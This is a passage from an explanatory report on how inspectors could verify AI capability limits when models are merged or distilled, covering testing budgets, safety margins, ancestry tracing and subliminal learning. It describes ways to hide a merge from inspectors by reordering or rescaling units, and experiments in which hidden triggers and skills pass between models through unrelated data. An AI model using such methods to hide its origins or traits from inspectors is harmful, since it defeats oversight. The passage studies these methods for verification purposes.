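Each pair can also be mixed in different proportions. If an inspector tried only nine proportions per pair, from 10 to 90 percent, there would be 11,025 merges to test. If the proportion could differ between the 32 layers of a model like Mistral 7B, a single pair would have 9³², or about 3 × 10³⁰, possible merges.

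Testing every merged pair of models would be feasible. With seven-billion-weight models and a thousand questions answered in 500 tokens each, testing all 11,025 merges of pairs would take about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the draft treaty's monitoring threshold. But testing one merge of every possible group would take about 8 × 10³⁰ FLOP, as much as 800,000 training runs at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

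If the 50 models came from five bases, with ten models each, there would be only 225 pairs and 5,065 groups of two or more models from the same family. Inspectors could test one merge of each group, though not every set of proportions. But popular families are far larger, and a family of just 100 models has about 10³⁰ such groups.

Distillation adds more combinations and doesn't require a common base. Any of the 50 models could teach any other, which gives 2,450 teacher-student pairs. If every model had 32 billion weights, fine-tuning a student for every pair would cost about $34,000 in total with s1's method, or about $7 million with DeepSeek's larger collection, not counting the cost of generating the teachers' examples. An international inspectorate could afford either, but neither would show what a student could learn from several teachers together.

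### Inspectors who merge and distil

Inspectors may not need to test every combination. They can merge and distill models as easily as anyone else, so they could look for the worst results themselves and add a safety margin. This is a good idea, but how well it works depends on how they search.

Testing merges at random gives surprisingly little protection. If a share p of all merges violates the limit, the chance that n random merges all pass is

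(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an inspector tests 1,000 merges and they all pass. The inspector can then be 95 percent confident that no more than about 0.3 percent of merges violate the limit. But if the true share is 0.3 percent, a developer who tries another 1,000 has a 95 percent chance of finding a violation. The inspector should therefore search for violations as a developer would, with an evolutionary algorithm and at least as many trials.

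The Japanese mathematics merge illustrates how a margin would work. With the better prompts, its best source model scored 38.8 percent and the merge scored 50.0 percent. Under a limit of 45 percent, inspectors would have approved the source model even though the merge exceeded the limit. If they had known from similar merges to allow for a gain of 11 points, they would have lowered the limit for source models to 34 percent and rejected this one.

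Allowing for later training can require a much larger margin. VibeThinker-1.5B beat DeepSeek's smallest student by 51 points on AIME 2024, from the same base model and within a year. To allow for a gain of that size, an agreement with a limit of 60 percent would have to reject any inspected model that scored above 9 percent, including many harmless ones.

This kind of testing gives a reasonable estimate of what someone could now achieve with the listed models, known methods and a similar budget. A developer might achieve more with an unlisted model, a better method or a teacher model released next year. Approvals should therefore expire, and inspectors should repeat the tests when a much stronger teacher or a closely related model appears.

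The inspectors would also need more access than an ordinary test requires. Scher and Thiergart note that effective evaluations may involve fine-tuning the model, and suggest doing this in a data centre that both countries trust. Security would also matter because, if the inspectors' search succeeded, they would have made the prohibited model themselves. They would need permission to make it and a way to prevent anyone from copying it.

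### Tracing a model's ancestry

Inspectors could save work by finding out where a model came from. Scher and Thiergart suggest cryptographically secure audit trails, which record each change to a model's weights. Such a record could show whether one model is a slightly altered version of another. The record for a merged model would have to list every source model. The method is not yet secure enough for use between hostile countries, and it depends on developers keeping records.

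Without records, an inspector can compare the weights. If a suspect model θ has the same base as a set of known models with task vectors τᵢ, the inspector can look for the combination that comes closest to it:

minimise ‖(θ − θ_base) − Σ λᵢτᵢ‖² over the λᵢ

If almost nothing is left over, the suspect model is very probably a merge of those models, and the λᵢ give the proportions. There would be a remainder if the merge had been fine-tuned further, or if one of its source models were missing from the inspector's collection. Zhou and Rodolà used the same kind of calculation to find how much of a jointly trained model a merge could reproduce.

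A developer could also hide a merge by reordering the merged model's internal units, which does not change its behaviour. The inspector would then have to match the units before comparing the weights. Distillation leaves no such trace of the teacher in the student's weights, because the student can start from a different base model. An inspector would have to look for signs of the teacher in the student's behaviour, as Chen and Du did.

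Inspectors can use models' ancestry to decide which ones to test first, but not to determine what a model can do. A model with no known relatives may still be dangerous.

### Making weights harder to merge or obtain

A developer could try to release a model in a form that works normally but merges badly. One method is to reorder the model's units, because averaging works poorly unless the units of both models line up. Another is to rescale them. Many networks contain units that pass on positive signals unchanged and block negative ones. Multiplying the weight going into such a unit by 10 and dividing the weight coming out by 10 changes the weights but not the output.

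Suppose a unit's incoming weight is 2 and its outgoing weight is 3, so the unit multiplies its input by 6. After rescaling, the weights are 20 and 0.3, and their product is still 6. But if someone averages this model with an unaltered copy, the weights become 11 and 1.65, and the unit multiplies its input by about 18. With thousands of units rescaled by different amounts, the merged model would probably be useless.

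This protection is weak against a determined developer. Anyone with the base model can estimate how the units were reordered or rescaled and reverse the change. The protection also doesn't prevent distillation or cover files that people have already downloaded. It might prevent casual merging, but an agreement shouldn't depend on it.

Keeping weights secret within a few data centres would be more effective, because outsiders couldn't merge them. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could keep a model encrypted so that only other approved chips could run it. Scher and Thiergart favour strong security around the data centres, but warn that protecting weights from the most capable governments could take many years.

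A ban on releasing weights would hurt hospitals, universities and small companies, which use open models because they can run and change them without depending on the original developer. The ban would also come too late for many models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with public weights, and concluded that preventing people from using those wasn't feasible. Even with a ban, developers that sell access to a model with secret weights would have to detect and block attempts to distil it.

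### What training data can hide

Inspecting a student model's training data may not reveal everything it learned from its teacher. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait, an effect known as subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. A teacher model is instructed to be obsessed with, for example, cats, and then continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student model fine-tuned on these numbers, which never mention cats, sometimes names cats when asked for its favourite animal. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, models of the GPT-4.1 class and Qwen2.5 7B. However, numbers from GPT-4.1 didn't pass the preference on to a Qwen model, which suggested that the teacher and student need the same base model.

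A second experiment used small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated it with 100 different sets of starting weights:

1. They gave a teacher and a student identical random starting weights. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning.
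2. They trained the teacher on 50,000 pictures of digits, using only the ten digit outputs.
3. They showed both networks pictures of random noise, and trained the student to match the teacher's three spare outputs.
4. They tested the student on real digits.

The student recognised 55 percent of the digits on average, whereas guessing would give 10 percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives the original result as over 50 percent. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) points out that the student's training includes no pictures of digits, no labels and none of the teacher's digit outputs.

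The shared starting point explains how this can happen. Let d be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be a table of how fast each spare output changes with each weight. If d is small, the teacher's spare outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. The student's first training step is then proportional to JᵀJd, and the overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

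d · (JᵀJd) = ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The first step therefore can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the pictures show. It usually moves the student slightly closer, including in the weights that affect digit recognition. This isn't guaranteed if the student has different starting weights.

The proof covers only one small step, so Kitkana and Arora measured all of training. In 78 percent of steps, the student's update also pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. When they removed that part of each update, accuracy fell to 10 percent, yet the student matched the spare outputs just as well as before. An inspector who checked only how well the student had learned its official task would have seen no difference.

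Researchers disagree about whether a shared starting point is essential. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer without it. They used small open language models and measured how likely each student was to name the teacher's favourite animal. The table shows how often a student exceeded every comparison student that had learned from a neutral teacher, and the median gain when it did:

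| Teacher and student | Students above all comparisons | Median gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

So transfer doesn't strictly require a shared start, but it is much stronger with one. Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all of a student's weights, which counts against the idea that the effect comes only from LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights.

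Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether skills can pass between models in the same way as a preference for cats, which is harmless and could be produced by a simple prompt. They trained a teacher model to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated requests. They removed anything about counting or spelling and trained a student model on the remaining answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 44.1 percent, and to 59.8 percent in a version that trained only some parts of the models. A student trained on answers from the original model, which had not had the letter-counting training, scored 26.6 percent.

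The student could already count letters a little, so the training may have drawn out an existing skill rather than taught a new one. Dubiński and colleagues therefore invented a task the student couldn't have learned before, predicting the four outputs of a small random network from its four inputs. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn this. The student then trained on the teacher's lists of words and answers to general requests, with all digits removed. Its predictions accounted for 38 percent of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92 percent for the teacher and 27 percent for a straight-line formula.

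The student thus learned part of a new skill, but only when it was trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens. With the teacher's text alone, it learned to answer with four numbers but couldn't predict their values. A customer who sees only finished answers therefore probably couldn't copy a completely new skill this way, but a developer with the teacher's weights could.

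Hidden triggers can pass between models too. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on number sequences the teacher had generated. The student answered in French 23.5 percent of the time when a prompt contained a woman's name from the teacher's training, and never when it contained a man's name or no name. An inspector who didn't know the trigger could easily miss this behaviour in both the data and the finished student.

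On-policy distillation makes the training data even less informative, because the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. Tang and colleagues found that preferences also passed to students this way. A few hundred different texts, used repeatedly, had about 90 percent of the effect of 20,000.

Training data is still useful evidence despite these results. Inspectors can still see reasoning traces and instructions for making weapons in it, and no experiment has shown a prohibited skill being passed on through unrelated data. But an inspector can't certify a student model as safe just because its data looks harmless. It matters more which model produced or scored the data, and whether that model has the same base as the student. Records of ancestry are therefore useful for distillation as well as merging.

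### Control of chips or low limits on capability

One view is that verification should focus on chips and on access to strong models, because tests can't cover every combination of models. Merging and distillation both need capable models to start from, and making those still takes thousands of chips. An agreement that controlled large training runs, protected the resulting weights and restricted access to the strongest teacher models would limit what anyone could combine. Baker and colleagues add that chips are easier to account for than data or algorithms, which take up little space, or electricity, which has many other uses.

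This view does little to address models already in circulation. Anyone can use the most capable publicly downloadable model as a teacher, and distilling it takes too few chips to monitor. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning experiment also fell below the draft treaty's monitoring threshold, and it used no teacher.

The other view is that limits on capability can still work if governments set them early and low. Scher and colleagues make a similar argument for limits on computation. Nobody knows at what point models become dangerous, so they want development to stop well before then, while controls on training are still enough. Once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to control who runs it, which requires much more intrusive monitoring.

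The evidence on merging partly supports this view. Merging has mostly recombined existing abilities, so if every available model's relevant knowledge were far below a dangerous level, a merge would be unlikely to close the gap. The rapid progress of small reasoning models gives the view less support.

A low limit would also prohibit many useful models. Baker and colleagues think more efficient chips and training methods make it unrealistic to expect a limit to hold back any particular capability indefinitely. They think verification can give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

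The better approach depends on whether a downloadable model already has the skill. Where none does, a low limit with a generous margin could work alongside chip controls, and each would protect the other. For some kinds of hacking, it may already be too late to set a limit early, because Zhipu's open-weight model was reported in September to be able to build complete cyberattack tools. An agreement could still slow the training of stronger models, but it couldn't recall Zhipu's model, so governments would have to put more of their effort into fixing vulnerable software.
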